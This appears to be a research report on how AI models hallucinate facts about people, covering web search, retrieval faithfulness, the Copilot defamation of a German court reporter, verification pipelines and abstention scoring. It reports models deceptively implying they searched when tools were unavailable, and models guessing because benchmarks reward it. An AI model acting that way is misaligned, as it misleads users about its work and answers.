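Commercial assistants now search the web instead of a fixed database such as AdamDB. OpenAI has tested several of them with PersonQA, a set of questions covering 18 categories of facts about people, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety and performance.

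OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives PersonQA results for two systems with web access. The reasoning model o3 answered 96.6% of the questions correctly and 2.4% incorrectly. ChatGPT agent, which can browse more thoroughly and use other tools, did slightly worse, with 94.3% correct and 4.3% incorrect. OpenAI says its earlier figures for o3 were worse because the model had no web access in those tests. The earlier error rate was 33%, according to a social media post reported in Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026).

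The next table puts this comparison beside two other tests by OpenAI. The PersonQA and SimpleQA figures are the share of questions the model answered wrongly. The biography figures are the share of claims that were false in responses to FActScore prompts.

| Test | Model | Errors without search | Errors with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o3 | 33% | 2.4% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 46% | 4.6% |
| Biographies | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
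| Biographies | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Web search reduced errors by about 90% on the question sets and by roughly three quarters on the biographies. For PersonQA and SimpleQA, the results with and without search come from separate reports, so small differences between versions of o3 may have affected them, but the reduction is much too large to be explained by those differences.

Search made a smaller absolute difference for gpt-5-thinking, because its biographies contained few errors even without search. But without web access, the model still answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. A biography can be limited to the facts the model is most likely to get right, but a user who asks for a thesis title or a birthday needs that particular fact. The SimpleQA result may be a better warning for such users.

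Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* quotes a *Nature* article in which Akari Asai, one of the creators of PopQA, describes an independent test of GPT-5 without internet access. The model got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o. In the same article, GPT-5's error rate on detailed questions about people and places was 1.4% without the web and 0.8% with it.

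Some of the remaining errors in OpenAI's tests come from mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI found that PersonQA's answers were partly out of date. For example, a model with web access could correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed and get no credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent's more thorough research turned up possible errors in Wikipedia that o3 had not noticed, so a system that copied Wikipedia would score better on such questions than one that checked it.

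OpenAI used o3 itself to grade the biographies, listing the claims in each one and checking them on the web in batches of ten. This grader can catch false claims that web pages contradict, but it may miss an error that the tested model copied from a page, because it may find and rely on the same page. It could also accept a claim that is true only of someone else with the same name. The 1.0% error rate for gpt-5-thinking with search may therefore be too low.

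None of these OpenAI results separates famous people from obscure ones, and the biographies cover only notable people. The results show that search greatly improves answers about people who are easy to find on the web, but they don't show whether it helps as much for someone with two or three short mentions online. PopQA suggests that finding relevant text would improve answers about such a person more, but that a search is less likely to find it.

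OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less useful for this question because its hallucination section has no PersonQA results and no comparison with search turned off. The section reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where users had reported factual errors by earlier models.

The same card does include a test on tasks that would normally require a search, with the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. In a similar test from 2025, where browsing tools were disabled or returned errors, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. A user who asks such a model about a person may believe it looked the person up when it answered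 entirely from memory.

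## Whether the answer stays with the record

A model can give an answer that differs from the record even when the right person's record is in its prompt. Whether an answer is faithful depends only on whether it agrees with the retrieved material, not on whether it is true.

The genealogy database's entry for Adam Kalai illustrates all four combinations, since it has the right university and year but the wrong thesis title.

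| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The entry supports it | Kalai's PhD is from Carnegie Mellon, 2001 | The thesis is *Better Computers for Better People* |
| The entry doesn't support it | The thesis is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* | The thesis is *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* |

Checking only whether the title is right wouldn't show whether the lookup had helped, because the model could have answered from memory without using the entry.

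### A test of both properties

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a small study by Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash, measured both. It used 80 questions that require several linked facts, such as which city is the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born. An open model, Qwen2.5 32B, answered them from memory and then with tools that let it search Wikidata for each name, choose a candidate, fetch that entry's properties and, if these weren't enough, read the start of the Wikipedia article. Three automatic graders compared the answers with reference texts that the researchers had compiled by hand.

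| Grader | Factual, from memory | Factual, with Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's hallucination model | 38.75% | 77.5% |
| AIMon's hallucination model | 32.5% | 60% |
| A language model as judge | 38.75% | 75% |

A fourth evaluator checked whether the retrieved material supported each answer, and rated only 54 of 79 (68%) as faithful. One other case was left out because the system did not use its tools and declined to answer.

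Vectara's grader accepted 11 of the 25 unfaithful answers as factual, and five passed all three factual checks. Those five were probably true statements that the model had added from memory. The Vectara grader also rejected 18 answers, 14 of them unfaithful, so three or four of the answers it rejected matched the retrieved material. Some of these may have been right. Alsayyed and colleagues found that the graders could mark an answer wrong for naming a different founder of an organisation from the one in the reference text, or for using a country's historical name.

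The percentages are rough because there were only 80 questions, not all of them about people. Still, lookup doubled the share of factual answers on one measure, but nearly a third of the answers went beyond what the system had retrieved.

### How an answer can leave the record

Suppose a record describes Halina Rudek as a painter, born in Kraków in 1948, whose teacher was Jan Wolny. A model could depart from it in three ways:

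- It prefers its memory: "Rudek was born in 1946", because an old exhibition catalogue in its training text gave that year.
- It adds plausible details between the recorded facts: "Rudek drew constantly as a child and moved to Warsaw after art school."
- It misreads someone's role: "Rudek taught the painter Jan Wolny."

### Memory against the record

To test whether supplied text overrides a model's memory, researchers put a false statement in the prompt and count how often the model repeats it. Repeating the statement counts as faithful because the answer follows the supplied text.

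Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, did this with 450 PopQA questions, mostly about films and books. In one version, the prompt contained a contradicting sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered from memory, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the sentence's answer.

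| Model | Sentence and question only | After its own answer | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

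In the remaining cases, the model kept its own answer or gave neither answer. After answering from memory, DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer 25.5% of the time, while the other models did so at most 5.9% of the time.

Ordinary RAG resembles the first column, because the record arrives with the question. The second column is more like a chat in which the assistant answers from memory, the user doubts the answer and a search follows. A system that looks people up before answering should therefore have less trouble with memory overriding the record than one that searches only when challenged. Resistance to the record was also weakest for obscure subjects, which should help people about whom little has been written.

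Some of the resistance was sensible. For example, Llama 4 Maverick didn't accept one of the false sentences, which named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

The instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five did so almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted the document's answer in 6.1% of cases and Claude in 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still did so in 70.8%.

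An instruction to use only the supplied text doesn't always work, though. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models this instruction along with passages that agreed with their memory or contradicted it. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was an implausible contradiction than when it agreed. One passage attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. Few records of people are that odd, but real lives contain unlikely facts, and a model might disregard those too.

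Older and smaller models depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. When a sentence assigned an athlete to the wrong sport, the models gave the remembered sport 22% of the time on average. This probably understates how strongly models favor remembered facts over the prompt, because the weakest models had few facts to remember. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. Changing only the phrasing of the question shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points, the shift seen in Qwen3-14B. A longer, coherent passage supporting the false statement made all 31 models more likely to accept it.

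These experiments used sentences and passages, whereas AdamRAG and similar systems supply fields. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested input closer to fields. They turned facts of local interest from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia into short structured statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and made altered copies by swapping in other real names, places and dates. They asked nine open models to write one or two sentences from each set of statements, adding nothing.

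The average score for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.49 for true facts and 4.44 for altered ones. For the two largest models, it was 4.94 and 4.92. Models occasionally followed their memory instead of the input. Llama 4 Scout dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, the real year, although the input said 2013. It also rejected 1848 as the year of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. Adding an instruction to treat the input as authoritative barely changed the average.

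The language of the answer affected the scores more than the truth of the facts did. The largest models scored 4.97 in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The smallest fell from 4.70 to 1.43, mainly because they often failed to write Upper Sorbian at all.

These results suggest that current large models seldom rely on memory over a plausible record supplied with the question. Wang and Song's test with celebrities' namesakes suggests the same.

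### Details between the recorded facts

A structured record gives a birth date, a birthplace and an occupation, but no story that connects them. Readers expect a biography to tell a story, which can lead a model to add sentences about early talent, formative years or a move to the capital. These additions rarely contradict the record, so they are hard to spot.

The tests by Kochelka and colleagues suggest that large models can avoid this when the task is narrow. Their main grader, Kimi K3, found unsupported information in fewer than 1% of the texts from the two largest models. For the three smallest, the rate was 3.6% to 12.8%, depending on whether the model took the facts to be true, altered or fictional. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which graded the same texts, put the rate for the largest models much higher, at 3.2% to 10.7%. Kimi K3's lower figures are more credible because its grades matched those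 of human graders much more closely.

Longer texts leave more room for additions. Average faithfulness fell from 4.53 when the input was a single fact to 4.36 when it contained four to nine. When Song and colleagues had models rewrite whole biographies, the error rate was 23.5% at best, and the mistakes included lists more specific than either source. Their measure was strict, counting any claim with more detail than the sources as unsupported, but the difference between whole biographies and texts of one or two sentences is still large. A user who asks where Halina Rudek was born is therefore likely to get a more faithful answer than one who asks for her life story.

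### The court reporter accused of the crimes he covered

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who reported on criminal trials for years. In August 2024, Microsoft's assistant Copilot falsely accused him of serious crimes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau* entry. He had typed in his name and location to see how the chatbot would present his culture blog. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and exploited grieving women as an undertaker, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*.

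These were accusations against defendants in trials that Bernklau had covered. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes Copilot's description of "a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau from Tübingen/Calw district". The description reads like a court report with the reporter's name in place of the defendant's. German newspapers often leave defendants unnamed, so the byline may have been the only full name in an article.

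The computing lecturer Simon Thorne offers a different explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). He thinks Bernklau's articles were in the model's training text, where Bernklau's name appeared near words for crimes so often that the model came to associate them. In that case the error came from the model's memory, but if Copilot found the articles through a search, it misread them. Neither account shows what happened inside the system, so the case is clear evidence of role confusion but weaker evidence about how retrieval causes it.

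Copilot also gave out Bernklau's address and telephone number. He filed a criminal complaint over the claims, which failed because no real person counted as their author. After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but heise online reports that they were back a few days later. Microsoft then set up a fixed reply to questions about the case. The reply explains the error and states that Bernklau is not guilty.

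The same mistake could affect judges, lawyers and anyone else whose name appears alongside a crime because of their work. James Keene's complaint about Google may describe another example.

A structured record with "journalist" in its occupation field reduces this risk. In the tests by Kochelka and colleagues, the two largest models reversed a relation in fewer than 1% of their texts, according to Kimi K3, and the smallest did so in about 3%. But many people appear in newspaper articles and have no database entry, so a system that searches the web for them has to work out their roles from running text.

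### Checking the text against the record

If models don't always stay with their sources, a system can check what they write. *AIstorian lets AI be a historian* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for biographies of Chinese historical figures in the style of classical Chinese histories. It first turns the source books into a knowledge graph, a network of names linked by their relations. Each name leads back to the passage it came from. To write about someone, the system looks up their name and the names linked to it, then retrieves the passages for all of them.

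A small language model, trained on expert biographies, then writes the text while other parts of the system, called agents, check it:

1. After each sentence, a verifier splits it into atomic facts and compares them with the passages.
2. If a fact isn't in the passages, the system writes the sentence again.
3. If a fact contradicts the passages, a router sends it to one of five specialised agents. One of them converts dates from the names of imperial eras to the Western calendar, for example, and another sorts out a person's several names.
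4. If the passages contradict each other, the system asks a human expert.

Human experts judged the results. The last column is the system's ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely the wording follows a biography by a historian.

| System | Biographies with an error | Errors per biography | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 75.0% | 1.64 | 70.45 |
| AIstorian without agents | 57.1% | 1.14 | 81.16 |
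| AIstorian | 39.3% | 0.43 | 80.54 |

Li and colleagues report a 47.6% cut in hallucinations, from 75.0% to 39.3%. The agents account for half of that cut. They reduced writing quality only slightly, with ROUGE-L dropping by 0.6 points, but Li and colleagues interpret this drop as some loss of creativity.

All the error rates in the study are multiples of 1/28, so the test probably covered 28 biographies, 11 of which still contained an error. That share is high given that AIstorian's search found about 94% of the relevant passages and the agents had checked every sentence. The model had only 7 billion weights, and a larger one would probably do better.

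*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) describes another method, retrieval-augmented correction, which is applied after the draft is complete. A language model splits the draft into atomic facts and labels each one true, false or not mentioned, according to the retrieved documents. It then corrects the false ones and rewrites the draft. In one example, a draft stated that the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan began his career in television dramas and films. According to the documents, he began in musical theatre, so the method replaced the claim.

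The table shows FActScores for biographies before and after correction.

| Model | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6% → 94.7% | 92.7% → 92.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.9% → 88.2% | 93.4% → 93.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7% → 79.8% | 90.2% → 91.5% |

Correction helped a lot when the draft came from memory, but very little when the model had already seen the documents. It took about four times as long as writing the draft alone. EVER, a slower method that searches several times for each sentence, raised GPT-4o's score with retrieval to 96.5%, but took roughly 100 to 150 times as long as an uncorrected draft.

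The gain may be small partly because the method keeps every fact the documents don't mention. Li and Flanigan also tried deleting these facts, but early results were worse. Keeping them preserves true statements that the search failed to support, but also embellishments. If a draft stated that Halina Rudek drew constantly as a child, and no document mentioned her childhood, the sentence would stay, whereas AIstorian would rewrite it. A developer has to decide which error is worse, and for claims about a private person's life, keeping unsupported sentences seems more dangerous than losing true ones.

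### Why citations don't settle the matter

Citations make checking easier, but the page a system cites may not support the claim. Alsayyed and colleagues logged every search and retrieved fact so that anyone could trace an answer to its evidence, but 25 of the 79 answers still went beyond that evidence.

Role confusion is even harder to catch this way. If Copilot had cited one of Bernklau's court reports, a reader who opened it would have found his name and the crime on the same page, and only a careful reader would have noticed that he was the author. heise online similarly argues that citing the newspaper articles would not have corrected the false conclusion.

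Developers can have a second model check whether each source supports the claim, but that model also has knowledge from its own training. Sun and colleagues describe a case where a passage recommended motor oil for toothache and an answer repeated this. GPT-4o was supposed to check only whether the answer matched the expected one, but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was false and dangerous. Over 50 examples, it agreed with human graders less often than the human graders agreed with each other. A model checking biographies might approve a true statement that the cited page doesn't contain, or reject one that matches the page but conflicts with what the model learned in training.

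### When the record is wrong or out of date

A model that always follows the record will also repeat the record's mistakes. The high percentages in Jeripity Venkata's first test show how often models accepted false statements. GPT-5.5 accepted 98.7% of them even when the subject was well known. A model usually has no knowledge of an obscure person to check the record against, so an error in the record will almost certainly reach the user.

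Checking the draft against the record makes this worse. Suppose the draft gives the correct title of Adam Kalai's thesis, but the system has retrieved the genealogy entry. Retrieval-augmented correction would label the correct title as false and replace it with "Better Computers for Better People". Li and Flanigan acknowledge that the method depends on correct documents. They found errors in ten of the 100 answers to general questions they examined. Incorrect retrieved text led to four of these, more than any other cause.

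When a fact has changed, the right choice between a record and the model's memory depends on which is newer. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the final in 2026, so a model that finished training in between needs to follow a newer text over its memory. But the record can also be the older source. If a database entry from 2025 lists OpenAI as Kalai's employer, a model's newer training data might show that he has left, and following the record would make the answer worse. It would help to date each fact, so the model can choose between sources, and to include the date in the answer, as in "at OpenAI as of 2025".

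Telling models to rely on their own knowledge when a document may be wrong made GPT-5.5 and Claude reject nearly every false statement, but for someone like Halina Rudek, the model's own knowledge is less reliable than the document. A better answer would report both the document's version and the model's. Models aren't very good at this yet, at least in tests by Sun and colleagues, who supplied two contradictory passages and asked for an answer that acknowledged both. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible.

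An error in a record is at least easier to correct than one in a model's memory. heise online reports that, according to OpenAI, filtering out false claims about someone would block everything about that person. In a database, an editor can change one field, and the next lookup will return the new value. But every copy needs the same correction, and the wrong title of Kalai's thesis is on both the genealogy site and Microsoft's site.

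## People with no record or an incomplete one

Editors can correct wrong entries in a database, but that doesn't help most people, who have no entry. AdamDB, the collection that AdamRAG searches, covers about 4 million people. Even if all were alive, they would be only about one in 2,000 of the world's population.

Some people have no record, and others have one that lacks the fact a user wants, such as the title of Adam Kalai's thesis. In both cases the search can't supply the answer, so the model avoids inventing one only if it abstains.

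### Who is missing

Part of the gap is deliberate. Wikipedia's editors generally accept an article about a person only if independent sources have covered that person in some depth. This rules out nearly all private individuals and also tends to exclude people whom earlier newspapers and books ignored.

*Lost and Found* (Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of these gaps. In one, Laouenan and colleagues built a database of 2.29 million notable people from 3500 BC to 2018. Women's share was lowest around 1750, at 5–10%, and had risen to 20–30% by 2018. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from modern editors' choices and how much from the fact that few women in 1750 could hold office or publish under their own names.

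For the period after 1950, women made up 22.5% of the people in the English Wikipedia and 27% in the other Western editions. A system that searches only in English will therefore miss some women whom a French or German search would find.

Having a Wikipedia article doesn't guarantee a full record. Yu and colleagues studied a million Wikipedia biographies from 2010 to 2020. By 2015, women and non-binary people appeared in as many language editions as men, but their articles were shorter and agreed less across editions. Song and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same problem on the English pages of the women they studied.

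### How often a missing entry is to blame

When a system with retrieval gives a wrong answer, the cause could be a missing entry, a failed search or a misreading. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* counts these causes across 1,200 failures on ViQuAE, a set of questions about people, places and works shown in pictures. Annotators sorted the failures by hand.

| Cause of the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The subject was not in the collection | 26.0% |
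| The question needed several linked facts | 15.2% |
| The subject was in the collection, but the search missed it | 12.1% |
| The question was ambiguous | 8.6% |
| The search succeeded, but the model answered wrongly | 8.2% |
| The system misread text in the picture | 7.4% |
| Other or uncertain | 22.6% |

Missing records caused more than twice as many failures as searches that overlooked an existing record. A perfect retriever would have directly repaired at most an eighth of these failures, and it could not have supplied the missing records.

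The percentages are rough. The paper acknowledges that some of its figures contradict each other, including two estimates of computing time that differ by a factor of eight, and the count doesn't separate people from places and works. The paper attributes the system's weakness on obscure subjects to gaps in the collection. Accuracy was 74.3% for subjects with more than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. But even the rarely viewed subjects had pages, so thin pages and poor searches probably explain part of the difference.

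When the collection has almost nothing on a subject, the search can return text about something else, and the system can give a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, the system was asked when an obscure monument was built. Wikipedia mentioned the monument only twice, and the search returned passages about better-documented landmarks nearby. The system answered 1923, but the right year was 1956. A search for a person with no record could go wrong in the same way, by returning text about a relative, a colleague or a namesake.

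### Adding the missing people

Old newspapers, letters and memoirs mention many people who are not in any database. Graciotti and colleagues tried to build Wikidata records for people who appear in 19th-century music periodicals but not in Wikidata. They chose six properties that Wikidata often lists for people, including family name, gender, occupation and date of birth. For each person and property, their method works as follows:

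1. Turn the property into a question, such as "What was this person's occupation?", and add the sentence that mentions the person.
2. Have a retriever search the periodicals for related passages.
3. Give the question and the passages to a language model.
4. Match the answer to a Wikidata entry, such as the one for "violinist".
5. Repeat this with other retrievers and models, and keep the most common answer.

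Graciotti and colleagues tested six retrievers and six language models against records they made by hand. Accuracy was high for gender and family name, promising for occupation and citizenship, and low for date of birth. No combination was best for everything, and mid-sized models with retrieval often beat larger ones.

The weakness on birth dates comes from what reviewers print. A concert review that mentions "Madame" and a surname reveals two of the properties, but reviews seldom include a singer's birthday, and voting among models cannot recover a date that the periodicals never printed. If a guessed date got into Wikidata, a later system would retrieve it and present it as a recorded fact. Leaving the field empty would be safer, although AdamDB's filters would then exclude the person.

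In *REVERSUM*, Adak, Meher and colleagues (2025) studied people whose Wikipedia biographies had been graded B or C by the site's editors, meaning they were informative but had room for improvement. The researchers collected 102 autobiographies and biographies of these people from the Internet Archive, a digital library. A postgraduate student checked the matches by hand, partly because several people can share a name.

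For each section of an article, the method retrieves the four most relevant pieces of the book. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, then picks the relevant ones, extracts phrases as evidence, checks that each phrase comes from the book, and writes a short addition. The check takes place in a separate chat that contains only the retrieved pieces and the extracted phrases, to keep out other information.

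Eight people judged 100 of the additions. They considered 92% suitable for the article, compared with 75% for additions from ordinary RAG, and 96% informative, compared with 67.5%. In an earlier trial, 56% of the additions from ordinary RAG only summarised what the article already contained.

The judges assessed whether each addition suited the article, not whether it was true. GPT-4 scored the additions 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness to the books, but a memoir presents its author's version of events. Adak and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

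The method also does little for the least-known people, because someone who is the subject of a whole book is rarely obscure, even if their Wikipedia article is poor. The sample includes Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, and the US president John Quincy Adams. The researchers excluded lower-quality articles, which often lack proper sections. The method left about half of the sections unchanged, because the book had nothing similar enough or because the model found too little evidence.

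### When the retrieved text is not enough

However much editors add, some searches will return text that doesn't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined what models do in such cases. They call a text sufficient for a question if and only if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the text. For a question about someone's birthplace, for instance, the answer has to be a place.

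The retrieved text must contain enough information to answer the question definitively. For a question about where Bob was born, it isn't enough to know that his mother was born in New York, unless the text also includes the fact that all her children were born there.

*A′* doesn't have to be true. The genealogy entry with the wrong title is still sufficient for a question about Kalai's thesis. Because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer, a system can apply it before answering.

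The definition can be used to detect that a fact is missing, but not that the retrieved record belongs to someone else with the same name. Suppose a user asks where Halina Rudek comes from, meaning a dentist who has no record. The search returns the painter's record, which contains a birthplace and no sign that the user meant someone else. The text counts as sufficient, and the model answers "Kraków".

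Joren and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge whether texts were sufficient to answer a question. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the text contained the known right answer matched the annotators' judgments in 81% of cases, but a working system can't do this because it doesn't already have the answer.

They then compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of the questions without it and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some decrease is desirable, since a model should answer when the retrieved text contains the answer. It is a problem when the text lacks the answer and the model responds anyway.

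The next table shows how often this happened in the 115 cases. The first three columns of figures cover the 52 questions with insufficient text, and the last covers the 63 with sufficient text.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong despite sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
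| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient text. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered one of them, it was wrong about four times in five. With 52 questions, a single answer can change a figure by about two percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

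These models are from 2024, and newer ones probably abstain more reliably. But the open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2026 still often leaned towards answering when the supplied passage lacked the answer.

### Deciding when to answer

Joren and colleagues advise against having a model abstain whenever the retrieved text is insufficient, because on three larger sets of questions the leading models answered 35–62% of such cases correctly. Some questions had only two possible answers. In others, the text supplied one fact the model was missing, or the model had learned the answer in training. These explanations seldom apply to an arbitrary fact about an obscure person, such as a birthday, so abstaining whenever the text is insufficient may be more sensible there than in general.

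Joren and colleagues instead combine two signals, the judgement about the text and the model's confidence in its own answer. They use logistic regression, a standard method for turning several signals into a probability:

probability of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the method fits the values of a, b and c using questions with known answers. The system abstains if the probability is above a cut-off, which the developer can set strictly for medical questions and loosely for creative tasks.

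Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it withholds the 30 riskiest answers, and six of those were right, 54 of the remaining 70 are right, or 77%. The user loses six right answers and avoids 24 wrong ones.

Adding the sufficiency signal raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10% in the favourable cases, compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma 2 27B on Musique, whose questions require several linked facts. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of these, and the fitted value of c was zero.

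The researchers also tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to abstain. In 400 of the 2,000 training examples, the text was insufficient to answer the question, and they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On Musique, the model's abstentions instead fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The training was unstable, so a better training method might work, but a separate check has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

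### Questions that assume something false

A search can also find no answer because the event in the question never took place. If Halina Rudek taught at an art academy but never ran it, there is no date when she became its director, though a search for one may well return pages about her teaching there.

Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*. Their system first answers from memory and stops if its confidence is high. Otherwise it searches trusted sites, then the wider web, and discards irrelevant pages. It writes a new answer, checks each claim against the pages, and returns an apology if it can't support an answer.

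The researchers compared the system with its underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, working alone, on 650 questions. A larger model rated the system's answer better 365 times and Llama's better 65 times. About 14 of those 65 questions had a false or unanswerable premise.

When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system retrieved pages about Argentina's victory in 2022 and confirmed the second win, although the 2022 win was his first. Other questions asked who had held a post between two dates. The system sometimes inferred the answer from neighbouring facts in a biography when it had no evidence for those years.

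The count of 14 cases in 650 includes only questions on which the model did better without retrieval, so it leaves out those where the model accepted the false premise both with and without it. The team also exceeded its quota of web searches, which left 64 of the 150 questions about who held which post without a result. Questions of that kind are the closest to looking up an obscure person's career. The model is also very small by current standards, and a larger one would probably notice more false premises.

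Haque and colleagues recommend checking whether a question is answerable before searching. That should work for Messi, whose victories a model may have learned in training. But the system can't determine whether Rudek ever ran the academy until it finds a good record of her career, and even a good record that doesn't mention the post isn't proof that she never held it. An accurate reply would be "I found no record of her as director" rather than "she was never the director", which could be another false statement.

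### Why tests reward guessing

In about 12 of the 65 losses, the system gave a long, hedged denial and the judge preferred the lone model's plain "no". Kalai and colleagues think the major tests also score plain answers above hedged ones, and that this is much of the reason models still guess after training.

When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers this way.

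They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The average score of a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.)

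The table applies the formula to three guesses about Halina Rudek, assuming the model has no record of her. Her name suggests she is Polish, so the model might assign an 80% probability to that nationality. It might assign 40% to its best guess at her decade of birth. A guess at her birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

| Guess | Right or wrong only | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
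|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality (80%) | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| Decade of birth (40%) | +0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| Birthday (1 in 365) | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

All three guesses raise the expected score under ordinary grading. With a target of 0.75, only the nationality guess does, and a birthday guess loses almost three points on average.

India's engineering and medical entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as the American SAT did in earlier years. Unlike earlier proposals to penalize language models' wrong answers, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and want the rule to apply to the mainstream tests that developers compete on. They doubt that extra tests for hallucination would be enough, because a model that always guesses would still outscore an otherwise identical one that says when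 it is unsure on most leaderboards.

The new rule could reverse some rankings. On the SimpleQA questions, ordinary grading puts OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a target of 0.5, o4-mini would score −51 points per 100 questions (24 right, 75 wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 (22 right, 26 wrong). Neither model was told of any penalty before answering, so these scores don't show how they would behave under the new rule.

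The argument explains why developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from that incentive. The failed attempt to train Mistral suggests that teaching a model when to abstain is hard in itself, so better grading may be necessary but not sufficient.

The rule also works only if the model's confidence is realistic. A model asked about the dentist may retrieve the painter's record and be 95% confident in a wrong answer. It would then give that answer at every target in the table.

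A uniform penalty, like FActScore, also doesn't account for how much harm a false statement does. Kalai and colleagues agree that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the product and the user. It is easier for the developer of a single product. If a mistake loses *c* points for each point a true answer gains, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). A developer who considers the harm of a false claim about a crime to be 99 times the benefit of a true one would require 99% confidence for such claims and could accept less for claims about nationality.

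### The cost of abstaining too often

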